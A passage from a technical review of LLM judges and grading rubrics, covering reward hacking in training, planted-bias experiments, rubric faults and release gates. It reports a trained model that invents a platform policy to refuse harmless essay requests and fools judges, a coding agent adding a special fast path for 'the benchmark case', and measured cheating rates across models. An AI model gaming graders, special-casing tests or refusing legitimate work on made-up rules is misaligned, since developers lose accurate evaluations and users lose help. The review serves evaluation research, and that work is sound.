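HealthBench gave a partly independent check, since it has its own rubrics and judge. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed near that level. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of judge and subject only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. *Checking the Checkers* reports large variation in one experiment, where five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed against the same kind of judge. A single training run without problems is therefore weak evidence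 that a judge is safe.

### What the weak judge got wrong

The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main groups. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share of cases | Example criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% | Names the drug and its maximum daily dose | Names only the drug |
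| Treats something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | Warns the patient not to drive after sedation | Mentions that sedation causes drowsiness |
| Accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | Recommends an MRI scan | Recommends imaging |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The model seems to have exploited a few ordinary kinds of careless grading errors more and more often, without finding unusual ones.

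That makes the errors easy to test for in advance. An auditor can write answers that meet only half of each criterion in a rubric, imply the required point, or stay on topic without making it. The designer can also split criteria that have several parts. Instructions alone are not enough, since partial answers were still the largest group of errors even though the judge's prompt required every part of a criterion to hold.

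### A warning that needs no panel

Calling three leading models for every criterion at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training and the rubrics.

At each check, the developer shows the model the rubric and has it write ten answers to each test question. The developer then calculates how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt, and how probable it finds the same answers without it. The gap is the average difference per token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

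gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

The gap is usually negative. As it approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers increasingly resemble the ones it writes when it can see the rubric. Those answers are a useful target because they were good before any training, when the panel gave the medical ones 0.75 out of 1, and their quality held steady throughout the runs with the weak judge. The model's ordinary answers should move towards them if it learns what the rubric asks for, but may drift away if it learns to satisfy a careless judge.

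In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge they could not be used to tell when to stop. Within each run, the gap also correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91–0.97, but both measures improved early in training, which alone would have made them correlate.

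The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which a developer has for its own model. It also uses the rubric as the definition of a good answer, so it cannot detect when the rubric omits important faults.

### Planting biases to see which ones a model finds

With a real judge, researchers rarely know which bias a model is exploiting or when it started doing so. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a known bias to the rewards. Their system, CHERRL, has one judge that grades answers against the rubric and another that checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, which earns the answer an extra 0.5 points. The model in training receives only the total, while the researchers see both parts.

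The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each pairing of four biases with two task sets. One set came from HealthBench and the other from VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions. They dated the onset of reward hacking to the step where total scores had diverged from the rubric scores and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Onset of hacking |
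|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Phrases of blessing | – | None |
| HealthBench | A particular layout | – | None |

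The odds ratio helps explain the order. It compares the odds of finding the feature in answers that did the task well with the odds of finding it in answers that did not, over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany good work, so training that makes good work more common makes the feature more common too, even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise had a ratio near 0.5, so it tended to accompany poor answers. Rewards for doing the task well discouraged it, and the model took far longer to find the bonus.

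Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, and how often a feature appears at the start must matter too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two runs without hacking had none because the features were rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have uncovered them. *Checking the Checkers* describes a consistent experiment in which the damage depended on both how often the model came across a trigger and how much it gained by using it.

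How fast a trick spread after its discovery depended on how hard it was to perform. In most runs, the planted feature became much more common within 100 steps of onset. The layout spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable model might not have this difficulty, so an auditor should not assume that a trick too hard for one candidate will also be too hard for the next.

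The planted bias did substantial harm even when it was discovered late. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The self-praising model trained on VerInstruct also did worse on a separate test of instruction following, scoring 23.7 against 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, by 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have preferred the self-praising model.

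Because the onsets were known, the researchers could also test ways of detecting hacking from training records. They built an AI agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and checks it by counting. Across the six runs, the best version's estimate of the onset was an average of 20 steps from the reference. Two monitors that examined the steps one by one missed the hacking in three runs. A blessing at the end of an answer may look harmless until a reader notices that nearly all recent answers have one. A developer can do a similar test by planting a harmless bias in a short training run and checking whether the usual monitoring detects it.

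### Agreement did not predict the result of training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether a good agreement figure predicts how a judge will perform as a source of rewards. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the correct judge and had it score about 164,000 answers. They used the scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges, some of which gave a score immediately while others reasoned first. They then used these small judges to train other models and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

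The table shows each small judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of 738 answers. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement | What happened to GPT-OSS-120B's scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with a rubric for each task | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
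| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 0.86 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 0.89 | Kept rising to a high level |

Models trained against the judge with the highest agreement, 0.90, still learned to hack it. Training against two judges with the same agreement, 0.86, led to opposite results. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B improved agreement but did not prevent hacking. Larger judges that scored immediately only delayed hacking.

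Even a judge that had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning could be gamed, as the researchers found when they read the trained models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the 4B judge, had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it invented a platform policy banning exactly that kind of writing, added a marker to suggest that its reply had ended, and then praised the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern.

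GPT-OSS-120B gave these refusals high scores even though its prompt contained rules against manipulation, and further changes to the prompt aimed at this trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on the newer version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared two answers. In creative writing, the 8B model won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, putting it above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. On harder technical prompts, it won only 39.1%. A second model, trained with a judge that compares answers, won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder technical prompts.

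A small model can learn to deceive much larger judges that took no part in its training. The larger judges were related to the 4B judge, which may have helped the deception carry over to them. The 4B judge had learned to reason from GPT-OSS-120B and may have acquired its blind spots, and OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Consistent with this explanation, tricks that worked on judges that had learned to reason by trial and error did not work on GPT-OSS-120B. The study did not test whether a panel of judges from several companies would have caught the refusals.

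Such a panel should share fewer weaknesses, but it will still share some. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. After any search or training test, people should therefore read some of the answers that the judge and the panel both rate highly. Here, reading a single refusal to write a harmless essay would have revealed the problem that the scores didn't show.

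The scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the models rose slowly for 700–1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the models found the trick only then. A shorter test would have missed it.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

If a model can exploit a criterion because every step rewards it in the same way, one remedy is to make the rewards less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge grades all the criteria as usual, but the reward counts only the ones that remain:

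reward = Σ m·w·s / Σ m·w

Here w is a criterion's weight, s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step. At least three criteria count at every step. The same criteria apply to all answers to a question, since otherwise an answer could win just because its criteria were easier. Evaluations use the full rubric.

A model can still earn points by opening every answer with a neat summary that satisfies "is well organised", but only at steps that include that criterion. An answer that is better in many ways keeps its advantage whichever criteria remain. Dropout adds noise but does not change, on average, which answers training favours. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition about why the method works, not an established mechanism.

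They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade them on other benchmarks. The table shows the average scores out of 100 that Claude gave the models late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
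|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Both dropout rates did at least as well as the full rubric in all of these comparisons, and the method added negligible overhead because it needs no extra calls to the judge. For the 8B model in science, the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 37% to 30%. Dropping 60% of the criteria, however, lowered the 8B model's medical score slightly below the full rubric's.

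Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 8B model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The full-rubric peak was 67.5, well above the 57.4 that the best dropout run averaged late in training, so a developer who could tell when to stop would gain more from stopping than from dropout. Using dropout as well would limit the damage if training ran too long.

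Near-duplicate criteria make random dropping less effective. If a rubric contains two criteria for the same thing and each is dropped with a probability of 50%, both disappear only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%, and it improved results further in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the model's answers did worse than leaving the rubric alone, possibly because it increased the pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit. Each condition was run only once, so the consistency across sizes and subjects is stronger evidence than any single difference.

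### Gaming without training or an attacker

Many pipelines never train a model on the judge's grades but still keep whichever version of a prompt or program scores higher. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that this selection is enough to produce gaming.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up programs for Apple graphics chips. After every attempt, the model received detailed measurements, and a new program replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Nobody told the models to cheat, and their weights never changed. At the end, Gallego ran each winning program on a configuration not used in the search, such as a different problem size.

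In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster on the measured configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the hidden configuration. Nine of the 16 programs were tuned specifically for the measured configurations, two gave wrong results on the hidden one, and three used strategies that suited only the measured data. The other two failures were not evidence of gaming, because the hidden configuration was already running close to the hardware's limit.

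In one search, Claude Opus 4.7's fourth attempt added a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The final program ran eight times faster than the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower on the hidden one. Models in training needed dozens or hundreds of steps to find a planted bias, but a model that can read detailed feedback and reason about it may need only a few attempts.

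A hidden test is no longer useful once its contents leak. Three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the final configuration, and four winning programs contained code written for it, so passing the hidden test didn't show that they could handle anything new. When Gallego removed this information from the descriptions and repeated the searches, this kind of code disappeared.

The scorer in this study measured speed and checked correctness without an LLM judge, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often candidates game rubrics. The finding that repeated selection with feedback can produce gaming by itself still applies to LLM judges. Gallego also proves a limit on how far reusing a test can inflate a score. The limit grows roughly as √(k/N), where k is the number of comparisons between versions whose results are reported back to the search and N is the number of test items. Using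 four times as many items would therefore halve the limit.

Adding test items does not remove a judge's bias, so a developer who revises a system based on an LLM judge's scores needs two comparisons. Using the same judge on new tasks shows whether the system has adapted to the test, and having a reference panel grade the same answers as the judge shows whether the system has adapted to the judge.

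### How readily the candidate cheats

The amount of gaming also depends on the candidate model. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for leading models acting as agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. These rates measure how often a model takes an opportunity to cheat, not how easily a particular judge can be deceived.

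A low rate of cheating still matters when a candidate has many opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes this point and notes that agents get such opportunities many times a day. If a model cheats on 0.8% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 attempts.

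A judge that passes dishonest work more often than honest work raises the share of cheating among the work it accepts. Suppose a judge passes 90% of dishonest attempts and 10% of honest ones. If a candidate cheats in 0.8% of its attempts, about 7% of its accepted work will be dishonest. If it cheats in 62.8% of them, the share will be about 94%. A judge that passed honest and dishonest work equally often would leave the shares at 0.8% and 62.8%.

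An auditor who runs a search with only a well-behaved model may therefore conclude that a judge is robust even though the model has hardly tried to exploit it. The search should include at least one model with a record of cheating, or one the auditor has told to look for loopholes.

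## Faults in the rubric that an accurate judge still rewards

A judge can pass every test described so far and still reward bad answers, because the fault may lie in the rubric. Suppose a benchmark asks how to treat a minor burn at home and uses this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 4 |
| Recommends a clean, non-stick dressing | 3 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 |

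A 900-word answer gives all of this advice but also tells the reader to rub butter into the burn and burst the blisters, which can cause infection. An accurate judge has to give it 10 out of 10, because no criterion mentions harmful advice. A short answer that is entirely correct but leaves out the dressing gets 7.

This is a rubric error. Awarding the 3 points for the dressing to an answer that never mentions one would be a judge error. A better judge makes fewer judge errors but applies a faulty rubric more faithfully. Agreement studies can't reveal a rubric error, since human graders who follow the same rubric also give the long answer 10, and so does a reference panel. To find one, somebody has to assess the whole answer without the rubric. If the judge and a careful human grader agree on every criterion, but no doctor would give the answer to a patient, the rubric needs changing.

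### The same judges with and without a rubric

The exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues measured counts only judge errors. To look for rubric errors, they had the medical model trained with their strong judge and the original model answer the same 500 prompts. The study's reference panel compared the answers once with the rubrics and once without. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

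When the judges worked without rubrics, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only in completeness. Its answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

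Judge errors made the decline worse. One panel member, GPT-5.4, scored the medical model's overall quality 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge prevented more than half of the decline in both domains, but not all of it.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the rubrics explains much of the rest. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one asked the judge to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding faults, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every mistake it might contain. A model trained on such a rubric gains by adding material and loses little if some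 of it is wrong.

The changes during training fit this explanation. The share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can earn those points by adding nearly the same sentence to every answer.

However, the researchers call this evidence correlational. Among the model's answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The model may have made more mistakes mainly because its answers contained more claims.

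The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for avoiding faults. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This smaller fall must come from the questions, which the trained model gave shorter answers to. The extra penalties can't explain it, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings saw no rubric at all. A proper test would train two models on the same questions with different weights for faults, which the researchers leave for future work.

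### Are judges without a rubric a fair standard?

The comparison shows that the two ways of grading disagree. Concluding that training made the model worse also requires trusting the judges that graded without rubrics, and their prompt favoured the original model. It told them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but these instructions amount to a short general rubric that counts against the trained model's style. The researchers had also checked the panel against human experts only on single criteria, not on overall quality.

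There are still reasons to take the panel's preference seriously. Each of the three judges individually preferred the original on 68–73% of prompts. LLM judges usually prefer long answers, which would have helped the trained model. In the study of legal answers by Yang, Chen and colleagues, direct comparisons recovered the intended order of quality far better than rubric scores did.

Doctors could settle the question by comparing a small number of answers without using a rubric. In 50 pairs, they would prefer the trained model's answer about 43 times if the rubric grades were right, and about 11 times or fewer if the judges without a rubric were right. A developer who finds such a large disagreement should run this check before deciding which grades to believe.

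### Nine faults to look for

An auditor can find many rubric errors just by reading the rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Snorkel AI, provides a checklist called RIFT, based on experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. Most of the examples below come from that study.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed", with no explanation of either term |
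| Ungrounded verification | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no answer key |
| Several requirements in one criterion | Ten points for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigidity | The rubric demands one particular programming library when others would do |
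| Redundancy | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackability | Points for listing ten advantages and ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | A haiku must include five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | In a decision memo, the filename earns five points and the right decision earns one |

The burn rubric is missing a criterion. Subjective language, ungrounded checks and bundled requirements tend to make graders disagree, so an agreement study may reveal them. With the other six faults, agreement can stay high even though every grader rewards the wrong thing.

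Weights are easy to overlook because each criterion can be sensible by itself. To check them, Aich and colleagues ask a panel whether each criterion is essential to the task. If n of N panel members say yes, the criterion's score is

(n − N/2) / (N/2),

which runs from −1 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). In 10 of 48 rubrics by human experts, this score was negatively correlated with the weights, so the less essential criteria tended to earn more points. But the panel consisted of five expert roles played by GPT-5.5. With only five votes per criterion, some of the negative correlations may be chance, and in others the human author may have been right. Real experts should review such a rubric before anyone changes its weights.

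The auditor can also calculate how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. In the worst case for each rubric, the answer kept 95% of the score on average. Even a well-designed rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria gives the same result, because a weighted sum cannot make any one criterion indispensable.

Aich and colleagues also tried to diagnose faults automatically. They damaged 60 expert rubrics in eight known ways to make 480 faulty copies. A statistical classifier using 17 measurements identified the fault in 75.0% of cases. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.8 identified it in 56.7% of cases, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. However, the classifier used the change between each original and its faulty copy, whereas Claude saw one rubric at a time. An auditor of a real rubric has no undamaged original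 to compare it with, so for now the checklist is more useful than the classifier.

### Measuring how a rubric performs

Some faults become visible only when a judge uses the rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, audits rubrics that apply to many prompts. It assesses four properties, including structure, reliability and fit to preferences. Three models check the structure, including whether each criterion tests a single behaviour and has clear limits. The researchers assess reliability by comparing grades from different judges, from repeated calls and from reworded versions of the rubric. They measure fit to preferences by how often a judge with the rubric picks the answer that people preferred.

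To test the fourth property, resistance to attack, one model reads a criterion and writes answers meant to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each answer that scored at least 7 is genuine or an exploit. The fool rate is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 and that the third model labeled exploits.

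Roy and colleagues applied the audit to rubrics from their own method and five other automatic methods. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among three judges.

| Method that wrote the rubrics | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Match with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
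| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |

High agreement between judges did not imply a low fool rate. Judges agreed with each other almost equally well when using the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics, but the fool rates were 33% and 52%. Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate and the lowest agreement. Its rubrics may be less robust than they look, because many of their criteria are very narrow, such as one about a function in a particular text editor. On one dataset, the average criterion applied to only 3% of prompts, which left the attacking model few criteria to exploit.

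The fool rates are approximate. When three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, they confirmed 16 of the 22 that the third model had labelled as exploits and found three exploits it had missed.

Roy and colleagues removed criteria that did not favour the answers people preferred. Brevity, for example, may distinguish many pairs of answers even though people choose the shorter one only half the time. Removing these criteria raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and two prompts.

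With the simpler of the two prompts, the three judges averaged 65.6% with the original rubric, 68.3% with the repaired one and 68.2% with no rubric. The repair therefore mostly undid the harm the original rubric had done. A rubric may still be worth having because it explains the grade, but a developer who claims that it improves accuracy should test the same judge without it.

### Rubrics written by language models

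Expert rubrics are expensive, so developers often have a language model write them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on questions that cannot be answered from the supplied documents. An honest answer must say so, even though the question is worded to push for a definite conclusion.

Eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 of these questions. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly. A smaller Claude model graded this answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 also checked whether its own answer was dishonest, using a prepared list of claims the documents did and did not support. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

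One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", which treated a lack of evidence as proof of no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4 mini. Opus 5's first place calls for some caution because Opus 5 also wrote and checked the attacks. The rates also depend heavily on the checking setup. In a test on 45 harder questions, the researchers kept one model's rubrics, the answers and the scores the same and changed only this setup. The failure rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the setup.

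Rubrics based on the prepared lists of supported claims did not fail on any of the 45 harder questions, partly because the checker used the same lists. Still, the result suggests that a model needs information about what an honest answer looks like before it can write a safe rubric. General safety guidance in the prompt was not enough to match this result. Tests for this fault should also include answerable questions, as the benchmark does, because otherwise a rubric that rewards every refusal would look perfect.

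### Rubric edits that pass a benchmark

Teams often revise a rubric to remove ambiguity, check the new version on a benchmark, and adopt it if agreement with people has not fallen. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edit can pass this check and still distort the judge's preferences on other questions. The researchers used an automated search to find edits that preserved agreement with human preferences on one set of questions but reduced it on another. The edited rubrics were coherent and read like ordinary refinements that shifted the emphasis among legitimate aims. On the second set, accuracy fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, although the judge model and the answers had not changed. Other models trained on the judge's preferences acquired the same distortion.

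These figures come from a search for damaging edits, so ordinary revisions should usually do less harm. But an honest editor who checks only the benchmark would still miss the damage, and someone could cause it deliberately without access to the judge model.

Developers should therefore manage rubric changes like software changes, keeping a record of every version and having a second person approve each edit. They should also test each new version on answers from every area where they use the judge, including answers the editor has never seen. Small edits need this test too, because even reordering the criteria can change scores.

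If the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, the test requires people to grade only the answers whose verdict changed between the old and new rubrics, because the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If the verdict changed on 40 of 200 answers, for example, people would grade those 40, and a fall of more than about 6 percentage points in accuracy across all 200 would be unlikely to be chance.

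### Penalties and caps

The most direct way to fix the burn rubric is to add a criterion, "gives advice that could make the burn worse", with a weight of −6. Under the points-earned formula, the long answer then falls from 10/10 to 4/10. A stricter fix is a cap, which could limit any answer with harmful advice to 2 points, however many facts it includes.

The second repair in Roy and colleagues' study provides some evidence that such changes help. A language model rewrote the criteria that attacks had exploited, using seven types of edit that included adding caps, specifying what the judge should not reward, and splitting a criterion into parts. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (0.53 to 0.52). A more aggressive version reduced the fool rate to 29.9% but lowered agreement to 0.49. The overall figures do not show which types of edit helped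 most.

A penalty works only if the judge notices the fault. Some of the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study already required answers to be free of errors. Judges using these rubrics marked the trained model as meeting those criteria slightly more often than the original model (39.1% against 36.2%), even though judges without a rubric rated its factual correctness lower. Either the judges overlooked errors when they applied the rubric, or the criteria covered only some of them. A penalty for "factual errors" is also an ungrounded check in RIFT's terms. The judge will probably apply it better if the rubric lists common errors or includes a reliable reference text.

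### Splitting compound criteria

Splitting a criterion such as "names the drug and its maximum daily dose" prevents a careless judge from giving full credit for half of it. The designer should divide the original points between the two parts, or the topic will count twice as much as before. Even then, an answer that names only the drug earns some credit, whereas an accurate judge would have given it none under the original wording. If naming the drug without the dose is dangerous, it is safer to keep the compound criterion or cap the score of any answer that omits the dose.

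There is little direct evidence that splitting compound criteria helps, because Roy and colleagues report its effect only in combination with other edits. Some automatic quality measures even give higher scores to merged criteria. When Aich and colleagues merged criteria, the rubrics' average relevance score rose because each merged criterion covered more of the task. A developer who selects rubrics by that measure will tend to choose ones with compound criteria.

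### Writing rubrics against adversarial answers

A designer can also look for missing criteria by trying to beat the rubric before anyone uses it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the defect. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

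The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The better answer scored higher in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the system did not construct complete answers, and to 72.8% when it constructed them without trying to beat the rubric, so both parts of the method seem to matter. When used as rewards to train three models, the rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

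This method can fix only the defects that the attacking model finds. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. The revised rubric catches the wrong continent, but another answer could get the population wrong. The rubric therefore still needs general penalties for unanticipated errors.

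### A second grade without the rubric

Comparing whole answers can catch problems that no criterion covers. The developer samples pairs of answers and asks a judge from a different model family which answer in each pair is better overall, without showing it the rubric. People then read the pairs on which this judge and the rubric disagree. The developer should present each pair in both orders and record answer lengths to see whether the rubric keeps favouring the longer one.

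If disagreements are rare, people can read all of them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, though, the two panels chose the same winner on only 27.8% of the prompts where each had a majority for one answer. With so much disagreement, reading 20 pairs should be enough to show whether the rubric rewards padding.

The score used to select candidates should not include the overall grade. If it did, candidates would also start to adapt to the weaknesses of the judge that gives this grade, and the developer would lose an independent check on the rubric.

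## Using the grades to pass or block a release

A release gate turns grades into a decision, so a judge's errors can let a bad version through or keep a good one out. A company that wants to gate new versions of a customer-service chatbot could proceed like this:

1. Fix the test items, say 400 customer questions with rubrics, before anyone grades the new version.
2. Have the new version answer them all, and run every check that ordinary code can do.
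3. Have the judge pass or fail each remaining answer, using a fixed configuration.
4. If the parser can't read a verdict after a set number of retries, count the answer as a fail.
5. Calculate the pass rate and its 95% interval. Release the version if the whole interval lies above the threshold, say 80%, and block it if the whole interval lies below.
6. If the interval includes the threshold, have people review the version. They should also review individual answers with doubtful grades.

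With 400 items, the interval extends almost 4 percentage points either way, so a version needs to score about 84% to pass automatically. Without this margin, a version whose true pass rate is just under 80% would pass almost half the time because it happened to get easier items.

The fourth step matters because unreadable verdicts can change the result. Suppose the judge passes 312 answers, fails 68, and gives unreadable verdicts on another 20. Leaving out those 20 gives a pass rate of 82%, while counting them as fails gives 78%. If the gate left them out, a version could raise its pass rate by writing answers that garble the judge's reply.

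### Gates and grades in real releases

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant that a company was developing for internal use. The gate assessed more than 20 internal releases in 38 runs over four weeks. To pass, a version has to complete 80% of its tasks, keep track of the context in 90% of research conversations, pass 95% of safety tests, cite evidence in 80% of the answers that need it, and respond within 15 seconds in 95% of cases. The gate rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, and holds it for engineers to review if it misses a threshold by less.

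The gate rejected two versions, and would have passed both if it had not measured evidence. However, some of its thresholds are lenient. Earlier versions completed 92–95% of tasks, so a new one could do ten points worse and still pass. The set of test questions also grew from 59 to 133 during the study, which makes pass rates from different weeks hard to compare. A developer who adds questions should test the current release on them too.

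This gate measures the system from records of what it did, without an LLM judge. When Maiorano compared the gate's results with a judge's on 60 cases, agreement was only slightly above chance (kappa = 0.13). The judge saw only the text of the answers, so it missed slow responses and requests sent to the wrong part of the system. But it found content faults that the gate missed, which is a reason to use both.

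The largest AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model, often including LLM-graded results. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), another model graded whether Grok 4 had correctly refused thousands of requests for help with crimes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on HealthBench, the rubric-graded medical benchmark.

To block a release based on grades, rather than just publish them with it, a developer has to choose a threshold beforehand, and that choice can decide the outcome. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on an automated audit of its behaviour, but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had called its most aligned model to date on that audit. Mythos 5.1 would pass if a new model had to do at least as well as Mythos 5, but fail if it had to do at least as well as Opus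 5.

### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

Even a carefully run gate measures how many answers the judge passes, which may differ from how many are good. The difference depends on the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails:

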